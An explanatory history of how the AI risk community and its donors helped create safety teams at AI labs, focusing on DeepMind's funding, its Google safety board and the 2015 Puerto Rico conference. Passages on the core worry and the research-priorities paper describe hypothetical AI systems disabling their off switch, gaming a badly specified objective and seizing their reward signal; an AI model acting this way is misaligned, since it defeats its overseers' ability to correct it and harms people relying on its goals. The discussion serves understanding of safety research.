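# How the AI risk community and its funders helped create safety teams at AI labs

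## The people and funders worried about AI before the labs had safety teams

An AI safety team is a group of staff at an AI lab who mainly research how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. "Lab" here means an organisation that builds the most capable AI systems, such as DeepMind in London or OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Those three labs set up safety teams between 2014 and 2022.

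Before the labs had safety teams, almost everyone who worked on AI risk did so outside the labs, in small institutes in Oxford, Berkeley, Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts. They and their donors and organisers formed the AI risk community. They believed, before it was common, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they worked to prevent one. Members of this community met the founders of the labs, invested in their companies, paid for research and trained people whom the labs later hired. It is hard to tell how much these efforts contributed to the creation of the safety teams, because some of the founders already had the same fear.

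### The core worry

The argument starts from the premise that people who give an AI system a goal will probably leave something out. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who put the consequence in mathematical terms. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because even a small gain in the objective outweighs any change in them. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome can be very bad even though the system did exactly what its designers specified.

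In a weak system this is a nuisance that somebody fixes, but a capable system may resist the fix. Being shut down or reprogrammed would stop it from reaching its goal, whatever that goal is, so a system that can model its operators has a reason to prevent both. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Edge, an online magazine of science interviews, that systems which discover an off switch "have instrumental reasons to disable that off switch". Such a system lacks what researchers call corrigibility. The argument does not assume that the machine is malicious or conscious, or that it misunderstands what people meant.

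The fullest statement of the case was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and grew into a book of its own. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, identified two claims that much of the argument depends on. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same intermediate things, such as self-preservation and resources. Together, they imply that a very intelligent machine with a carelessly chosen goal is dangerous by default.

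Brundage also collected objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread over so many people and places that no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher, found little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that growing complexity might limit how far intelligence can increase. These three objections concern how fast and how far AI might surpass people. They don't answer the point about flawed goals, though slower progress would give people more chances to notice and repair a flaw. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had addressed that point more directly, arguing that useful AI might come first as a tool that answers questions, with no goals of its own to defend.

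The book changed who was willing to discuss the subject. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended it. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) credited the response to the book and to a January 2015 conference with the continued rise in interest that let his institute consider hiring faster.

### Four organisations

That institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, whose best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since early 2013 it had concentrated on mathematical problems in the design of safe superhuman AI. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), it began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by the following March. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) observed that MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. The labs were relying on deep learning, so a lab that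 wanted to act on MIRI's concerns could not simply adopt its research.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It studied many large risks and hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. According to Sandberg, 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

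Two younger organizations added prestige and contacts. Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012. It had no premises or long-term funding at first, and a seed donation from Tallinn paid for setting it up, according to a 2013 forum post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched at MIT in May 2014. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists its five founders as Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.

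The four organizations divided the work. MIRI described its part as defining open problems and making technical progress on them, while the others did more of the public outreach, coalition-building and pitching to grantmakers. They were not independent of each other, however. Tallinn co-founded two and gave money to the other two, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director.

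Many of the people involved also belonged to effective altruism, a research field and movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and act on them. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. An early paper by Ord showed that some health programmes in poor countries achieve vastly more than others for the same money. The same kind of comparison led effective altruists to large dangers that few people were working on, which in 2014 included AI.

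### The donors

Tallinn became interested in AI risk in 2009, when a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners kept him from his daily work there. He read Yudkowsky, met him and began to donate money. He told Edge that he also introduced people to one another and used his reputation to make the arguments respectable. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) instead traces his concern to his early investment in DeepMind. That is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's dates, since DeepMind did not exist until 2010. The order matters because Tallinn could have brought the concern to DeepMind only if he had it before he invested.

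Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was the most famous donor and one of the last to get involved. Kahn reports that Bostrom's views influenced him, and in early 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million for research.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, eventually mattered more than either. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began inside GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2014 it was still deciding what it thought about AI. Its August 2015 review, published by GiveWell and labeled a "shallow overview", concluded that the risks were highly uncertain but worth preparing for. Two scientific advisers helped shape that view: Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded and headed Anthropic.

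### A small field beside a large company

The same GiveWell review put the yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, based on revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014 and about £700,000 for FHI in 2013. CSER and FLI were too new to have figures. Not all of FHI's money went to AI, and a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts tried to count only the part that did. Farquhar estimated $1.75 million for the whole field in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI, then $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. The later totals are rougher because they include researchers at companies, whose time Farquhar estimated from conversations and valued at a flat $300,000 a year.

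Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind in January 2014 (MIT Technology Review, *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, 2014), over two hundred times what the safety field spent that year. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* puts DeepMind's staff and related costs at £44.2 million in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016. The 2015 figure was nearly $70 million at the exchange rate of the time, about twenty times Farquhar's estimate for all AI safety work worldwide. A grant of the size the community could afford would have made little difference to DeepMind's budget, but it could change the career of a doctoral student or double the research staff of an institute that had one researcher.

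In 2014, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. DeepMind's founders talked about the danger of AI, and Google had promised a safety and ethics review board. Companies tested their software and guarded it against attack, and computer scientists had long worked on proving that programs behave as specified, but AI Impacts counted such work only if the people doing it saw themselves as working on AI safety. By that definition, industry safety research began only in 2015. By the end of 2016, DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them newly arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had between a half and one and a half each. MIRI had seven. With numbers this small, one or two hires can largely determine whether a lab has a safety team at all.

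### Four routes into a lab

Outsiders could try to persuade a lab's leaders. In January 2011 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the newly formed DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference devoted to AI, where the organisers circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Persuasion takes few resources, and in a young company convincing a few leaders may be enough. It is also the hardest approach to trace, since a conference programme doesn't show whether anyone who attended changed their mind.

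Paying for research was slower and easier to document. A donor could support academics whose results a lab might use, or give to the lab itself. Much of this spending was field-building, which Sandberg describes as convincing other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, and setting up the agendas and organisations that let it continue. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy gave a founding grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley. Field-building can influence a lab without any contact with it, by making safety a respectable subject for ambitious researchers to study.

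Outsiders who had something a lab wanted could also bargain for a say in running it. An investor might ask for a promise about safety, the sellers of a company for a review board, and a large donor for a board seat. This is the strongest form of influence if someone can enforce the terms once the lab has the money.

Finally, the community could supply staff. MIRI reported that about 85 people had attended its local study groups by early 2015, and it helped pay for a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. By early 2017, several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and FLI to DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Impacts pointed out that such moves take researchers away from other teams, so the field may gain less than the growth of the labs' teams suggests. It conceded in a footnote that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind.

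### Influence or prior agreement

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, worried about AI without any prompting from donors. In 2011 he called it the "number 1 risk for this century". NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quoted the remark when Google bought DeepMind. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do) and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many of them thought it "completely bonkers".

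A founder with Legg's views would be likely to accept an invitation from Bostrom, take Tallinn's money, and eventually hire safety researchers. If those views explain all three, the fact that the invitation and the money came first is only weak evidence that they led to the hiring. The community also chose to approach people who would listen, so contact with the community and an interest in safety would occur together even if the contact had no effect.

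It is also unclear whether Legg counts as an insider whom outsiders might have influenced. In 2011 he gave an interview to LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a blog FHI had helped to start, and he discussed the same ideas as Yudkowsky's readers. He may have developed his concern on his own or partly through earlier members of the same community.

To judge the effect of a particular grant, meeting, investment or hire, we need to ask what the lab would have done without it. The lab might have formed no safety team, or the same team two years later, or a smaller one, or one that studied different problems. Open Philanthropy's staff also considered whether funding would make a difference. GiveWell warned in its review that others might do the most important work anyway once the dangers came closer, which would make early spending redundant. The Open Philanthropy staff replied that a research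 field takes years to mature and that the dangers might arrive early.

The effect of one grant or investment is a separate question from the effect of the whole community. Another investor might have replaced Tallinn at DeepMind within weeks, but without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their readers, there might have been no safety researchers for a lab to hire. The effect of a single grant or investment is easier to judge because people recorded the relevant facts at the time: who else was offering money, when the lab made its decision, and whether its plans changed after the outsiders appeared.

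Later recollections deserve more caution. The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford shut in April 2024, says that leading AI labs now pursue topics that once survived at the margins of a philosophy department. That is true, but it doesn't show that the labs got those topics from Oxford. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, warns that his history of it is biased and incomplete, and he gives many of FHI's outside associates most of the credit for building the field.

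## DeepMind: early investors and the safety board promised by Google

Shane Legg knew people in the AI risk community before DeepMind existed, and they led the company to its first large investor. The Canadian Singularity Institute gave Legg a research prize for his doctoral thesis, which proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, according to TEDAI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*. He then went to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had turned to neuroscience. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a history of DeepMind called *The Infinity Machine* in 2026, told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that they met at a lecture on AI safety. In 2010, Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their schooldays, set out to raise money for building AGI.

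### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, who had made a fortune from PayPal and Facebook, was one of the few investors interested in AI at the time. He paid for the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky had started. (The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer control what follows.) According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's history, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced both of them to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), also credits Yudkowsky with bringing Hassabis and Thiel together.

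The journalist Hal Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the summit. He lectured there in August 2010 on what neuroscience could teach the builders of AGI, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. Thiel later contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

Thiel's investment can hardly be called safety funding. He was the biggest donor to Yudkowsky's institute, yet he told the 2009 summit that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. His money was also hard to replace. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of an interview, recounts that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people regarded AI as a dead end. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind would probably have started later or with less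 money. So the AI risk community's best-documented contribution to DeepMind was helping it get started, even though people in that community thought AGI might be a catastrophe.

### Tallinn's "invest-to-be-heard"

Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind because of the danger from AI. He explained his reasons in a talk at the January 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and the Future of Life Institute published the talk. A four-hour meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009, over a year before DeepMind existed, had persuaded him to take the danger seriously.

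Tallinn noticed that almost nobody influential apart from Thiel paid attention to Yudkowsky's arguments. He could lend them his reputation, and he could also go to AI companies himself to make sure they had heard them. In early 2011 he approached Hassabis after seeing him present at a conference, possibly the one FHI held in Oxford that January. The conversation led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind and then to join its board of directors.

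Tallinn called this approach "invest-to-be-heard". Being an investor let him "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen. He later did the same, to a lesser degree, with another AI start-up, Vicarious. He gave a further reason in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "I want to displace money that doesn't care." Presumably he reasoned that a start-up sells a limited number of shares, so when people worried about AI risk buy them, fewer go to indifferent investors, and the founders face less pressure to put profit ahead of caution.

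Tallinn's stake in DeepMind was too small to displace much other investment. He took no part in the first funding round. Correcting a later account, he said his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Reports of the price Google paid range from about $400 million to $650 million, which would make his share worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million. A 1 per cent stake gave him little voting power, but he was a director and had access to the founders, so the case for his influence depends on whether he changed their minds.

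Tallinn's own evidence on that point is thin. He said in the Puerto Rico talk that the safety concerns he and Nosek promoted "did indeed resonate with the deepmind team". He cited DeepMind's help in organising the conference and its signature on an open letter about making AI robust and beneficial. Signing a letter takes little effort. Organising a conference takes more, but founders who already agreed with Tallinn would have done that too. He also had good reason to be generous to DeepMind at an event it had helped to organise.

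One story from the talk hints at a difference in outlook between Hassabis and Tallinn. Over lunch, Hassabis offered to show Tallinn "something cool", a video of DeepMind's program playing Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The program had learned to send the ball behind the wall and let it destroy the bricks from there. Part of Tallinn marvelled at it, but he also thought he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", with a sudden ability that nobody had expected.

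### Musk's $5 million

DeepMind founder Hassabis met Elon Musk in about 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and then visited SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Walter Isaacson's account in Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk told him in the canteen that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told Musk to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

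Musk gave the same reason publicly in a 2014 television interview, transcribed in the forum post *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. He said he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not for the return, because he thought the outcome could be dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk also recommended, did not come out until 2014. If Isaacson's account is right, Musk, the most famous of DeepMind's worried investors, got at least some of his worry from DeepMind.

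A few weeks after the conversation at SpaceX, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and its chief executive at the time. Musk had invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, and Google's purchase of the company put it out of his reach. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, suggests that Musk's bragging about his investment may have helped prompt that purchase.

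### The terms of the sale

By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook wanted DeepMind. Accounts differ on why Hassabis agreed to sell. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. According to *Book review*, Mallaby describes growing difficulty in raising money, and Thiel had declined to invest further because DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. Metz and colleagues stress the price of talent. Google had just won an auction to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two students for $44 million, and DeepMind had dropped out of the bidding early.

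Mallaby is probably the best guide to what Hassabis was thinking, since the two spoke for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and Hassabis refused to talk to him. Mallaby's interviews also let Hassabis present his own side at length, although Mallaby drew on critics too, including Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis.

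DeepMind's founders insisted on two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use the company's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to the conditions, and the founders sold to Google in January 2014.

Turning down money is good evidence that the founders were serious about the safety board, but they had other reasons to prefer Google. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. It is therefore hard to know how much the founders would have given up for the board alone.

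Musk and Nosek tried to stop the sale with their own bid. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), they spent an hour on a Skype call with Hassabis from an upstairs closet during a party in Los Angeles. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. It was doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's backing, and the bid failed. Google bought the whole company, so the early investors lost any say their shares had given them.

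Hodson found that Google and DeepMind had put the promise of a board into a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which they signed in the year before the sale. Senior London barristers had drawn it up. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work.

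This arrangement had two weaknesses. The agreement covered AGI, so it had little to apply to while DeepMind was building programs that played games. And according to another of Hodson's sources, all three founders sat on the board, so it might protect DeepMind from Google but would be a poor check on DeepMind itself.

### The board's one meeting

The board first met on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller version of the Times article, lists some of those present. Google's side was Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chairman, Eric Schmidt. Besides Musk, the outsiders included Reid Hoffman, an investor who had worked at PayPal, and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who had helped start effective altruism.

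DeepMind's founders said they were pushing ahead but knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He argued that AI could cause a surge in disinformation and replace so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He said Google would have to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page thought AI would create more jobs than it took away.

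This dispute was about jobs and money, and it barely touched the problem that had brought Tallinn to DeepMind, which was that a capable machine might pursue a badly chosen goal. The members were unlikely to agree on that problem either, because Musk and Page had argued about it at Musk's birthday party the month before. Page looked forward to digital minds that competed with people, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. The board was also flawed in its makeup, since three of the people in the room ran the company it was supposed to restrain. Musk dismissed the board as "basically bullshit", R&D World reports, and it never met again.

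Within months Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a new rival to DeepMind. Hassabis felt betrayed. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they listened to DeepMind's plans, "then used what they had heard to double-cross him". Hassabis was also angry because he had hoped that the best researchers would build advanced AI together in a single project, with nobody to race against.

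The timing fits the accusation, but Musk also had motives that predated the meeting. He had been bitter since DeepMind rejected his bid in early 2014, and he quarreled with Page weeks before the board convened. He would quite possibly have backed a competitor even if the board had never met. Still, the episode showed why such a board was hard to recruit. Few outsiders had the standing to challenge Google's leaders, and those who did could also afford to fund a rival.

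### Later attempts at independence

In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google, as they grew more worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google responded by raising the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

DeepMind had meanwhile tried outside oversight on a smaller scale. Suleyman ran its health division, which handled sensitive patient records from British hospitals, and set up an Independent Review Panel for it. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he suspected the panel was window-dressing. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed at the request. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying that members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company openly. In November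 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division, which the panel had no way to prevent. The partner hospitals got three days' notice.

DeepMind also had an internal review committee, which Fortune (2022) described in an article on the company's approach to ethics. The team behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, made six formal presentations to the committee. John Jumper, who led the team, almost always found the committee's recommendations reasonable. One person involved described its role as "more like a consultancy". Such a committee may well improve individual projects, but it is very different from an independent board with legal control over AGI.

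Hassabis eventually lost faith in the idea of a safety board. *WilliamKiely's Shortform* quotes him telling Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures" and that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He may be right, but one meeting of a board with such conflicts of interest doesn't tell us much about what a better one could do.

The ban on military use did not last either. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, Google agreed that year to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wanted, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to prevent the deal, failed and resigned. The commentary calls the outcome a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that something like this would not happen.

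### Did the investors cause the interest in safety?

DeepMind's technical safety group formed in about 2015 and 2016, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was an early recruit. Google had owned DeepMind for at least a year by then, and the early investors no longer had shares they could use to press the company. If they helped bring the group about, they did so earlier, by persuading the founders. Legg now leads the group's successor, the Technical AGI Safety team.

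The founders do not seem to have needed much persuading. Legg was calling AI the century's greatest risk in 2011, the year Tallinn first approached Hassabis. Hassabis raised the danger with Musk, and according to the accounts of the sale, the founders demanded the safety board, and Suleyman was the keenest of them. Talk of danger did help win over Musk, and a sceptic could argue that it was useful to a company seeking money from worried rich people. But it would not have done much to win over Thiel, who wanted AI to arrive sooner and supplied most of the first £2 million, and the founders' conditions stood in the way of a richer offer from Facebook.

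So the founders probably chose investors who shared, or at least tolerated, the concern they already had about AI risk. Tallinn and Nosek may have strengthened that concern. A director who keeps bringing up a subject can stop a busy start-up from neglecting it, and such conversations leave little evidence. But DeepMind would very likely have asked Google for a safety board and later hired safety researchers even if Tallinn had never invested.

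The community can more plausibly claim to have influenced DeepMind through its ideas than through its money. Legg had met Yudkowsky years before the 2010 summit, and both belonged to a small circle of people who took AGI seriously. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI.

By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He complained of "a dissonance between privately being concerned" and avoiding any public step that would address the problem. He also believed the leading companies were moving so fast that even the conscientious ones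 could no longer keep AI under control.

That verdict may be too harsh, at least for DeepMind. A pause is a lot to ask of a company in a race, and Tallinn originally wanted only for AI companies to hear the safety argument from someone they would take seriously. DeepMind's leaders heard it, helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and later employed people to work on the problem. But they would probably have done most of this without him, which weakens the defence. By the same reasoning, he bears less of the blame for speeding up the technology, since a late investor with 1 per cent can have added only a little to DeepMind's pace.

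## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Before 2015 the AI risk community mostly reached the labs through private introductions and investments like Tallinn's. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, took a more public approach by holding a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The conference, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", brought together AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). By the end, nearly all participants had signed an open letter on AI research, and Elon Musk had promised FLI $10 million for grants.

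### Organisers, money and rules

Funding for the conference came from within the AI risk community. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn, FLI and Cambridge's CSER with funding and organisational support. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave two slightly different accounts. In an article for CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, he wrote that FLI and CSER organised the conference and Tallinn paid for it. In the version on FLI's site, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he named FLI as the only organiser and both FLI and Tallinn as funders. The difference matters little, since Tallinn had co-founded both organisations.

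The labs had a large part in the planning, at least on paper. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, as did Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The other six members were academics, and only one, the physicist Max Tegmark, ran an organisation concerned with existential risk. Members of such committees often do little more than suggest speakers and lend their names, and FLI listed a separate group of local organisers. Still, DeepMind's founders were willing to be named publicly as organisers of a meeting about the dangers of their own technology.

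To encourage candour, FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Many speakers later released their slides, but there is little record of the arguments that followed the talks, so the evidence on whether anyone changed their mind in San Juan comes from a few recollections.

### The programme

On Saturday morning four speakers introduced the themes of law, economics, the route to human-level AI and its long-term future. Stuart Russell spoke last. The afternoon session covered jobs and growth. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers asked them to leave the machines' goals and ethics for later. Monday morning's session covered law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and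 Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sat on the panel. After lunch on the first two days, participants had more than two hours free for informal discussions on the beach.

The hosts were most worried about an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that would bring about the singularity. The session on it, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", took place late on Sunday afternoon. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave talks. The panel included Legg, Yudkowsky, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had made the idea of a technological singularity famous. No prominent opponent of the idea spoke or sat on the panel. Robin Hanson, who doubted that any one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, was on the economics panel instead.

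Tegmark had expected trouble, and told The New Yorker (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015) that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by the time Bostrom's session began "people were ready to listen to each other". The order of the programme may have helped. Researchers who would have stayed away from a conference on superintelligence could come for the sessions on employment and driverless cars, and they had spent two days with people worried about superintelligence before the subject came up.

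### The participants

*The Future of AI*, the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, lists at least eleven people who worked for Google, four of them at DeepMind. MIRI and FHI together had about as many.

Six of the younger researchers matter for what happened later at the labs. Ilya Sutskever worked on neural networks at Google and would help found OpenAI later that year. Laurent Orseau, who wanted to build a practical theory of AGI, had joined DeepMind the previous September. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt was studying machine learning at Stanford. Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, was helping to run the event for FLI, as was János Kramár, who had spent part of the summer of 2010 at MIRI's forerunner. The caption of the group photograph also names all six.

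Some of them already had ties to the AI risk community, so the conference did not convert them all. Krakovna and Kramár were hosts, Steinhardt was advising Open Philanthropy, and Christiano had been blogging about AI and philanthropy. Sutskever had the least obvious earlier connection, and there is no record of what he said in San Juan.

The meeting also affected Open Philanthropy, a future funder, whose staff had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments about AI risk. According to GiveWell, they paused that work when they heard about the conference and attended it instead. The conference booklet lists Howie Lempel, who worked on the investigation.

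### The open letter

FLI released the letter within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported that the first signatories included more than 70 scientists and safety researchers.

According to the four-paragraph letter, AI has begun to make money, so even small improvements attract more investment, and the benefits could be enormous, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. The field had so far worked mostly on making AI more capable. The letter recommends more research on also making it "robust and beneficial", and sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

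People from most of the leading companies signed. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes DeepMind's three founders and four of their staff, among them Orseau. Norvig, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton signed from Google, Horvitz from Microsoft, and Yann LeCun from Facebook, where he ran the AI laboratory. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal also signed; he, Hinton and LeCun are the three researchers best known for developing deep learning. So did the presidents of two large AI societies. One of the societies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), printed the text under the same title in its journal, *AI Magazine*, in 2015, with a note that nearly 7,000 people had signed. The total eventually passed 11,000.

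### The research priorities paper

An attached document detailed the "concrete research directions" that the letter mentioned. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is the finished version. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI and Tegmark headed FLI, and two others from FLI, Kramár and Richard Mallah, contributed heavily to the first draft. Hassabis and Horvitz were among those who commented on it. So the AI risk community, together with Russell, wrote most of the agenda that the labs' leaders endorsed. The paper also cites at least six of MIRI's technical papers, which had rarely reached such a prominent audience.

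The short-term half begins with economics and law. Its questions include which jobs machines will take over first, and how the law should treat a carmaker whose self-driving cars halve the 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States but who faces 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. It then covers computer science, divided into verification, validity, security and control. The long-term half covers the same four areas for systems that might outperform people at most intellectual work.

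Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, or, in the paper's phrase, asking "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, by proving mathematically that it met a specification. A robot is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the environment in which it will act. A system that rewrites itself is harder still, because it should ideally prove that an improved version will reason correctly before switching to it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor using the same or stronger logic will reason correctly. MIRI was working on this problem.

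A system can pass verification and still do harm. A proof about an AI system has the form φ → ψ, meaning that if the environment meets the assumptions φ, the behaviour meets the requirements ψ. The proof is useless if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Choosing the right requirement is the central problem of validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

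The paper warns of a similar failure in more capable systems trained by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A sophisticated agent may find that the easiest way to get more reward is to take over the reward signal. One proposed remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers what people want from how they behave, so that nobody has to write the goal down.

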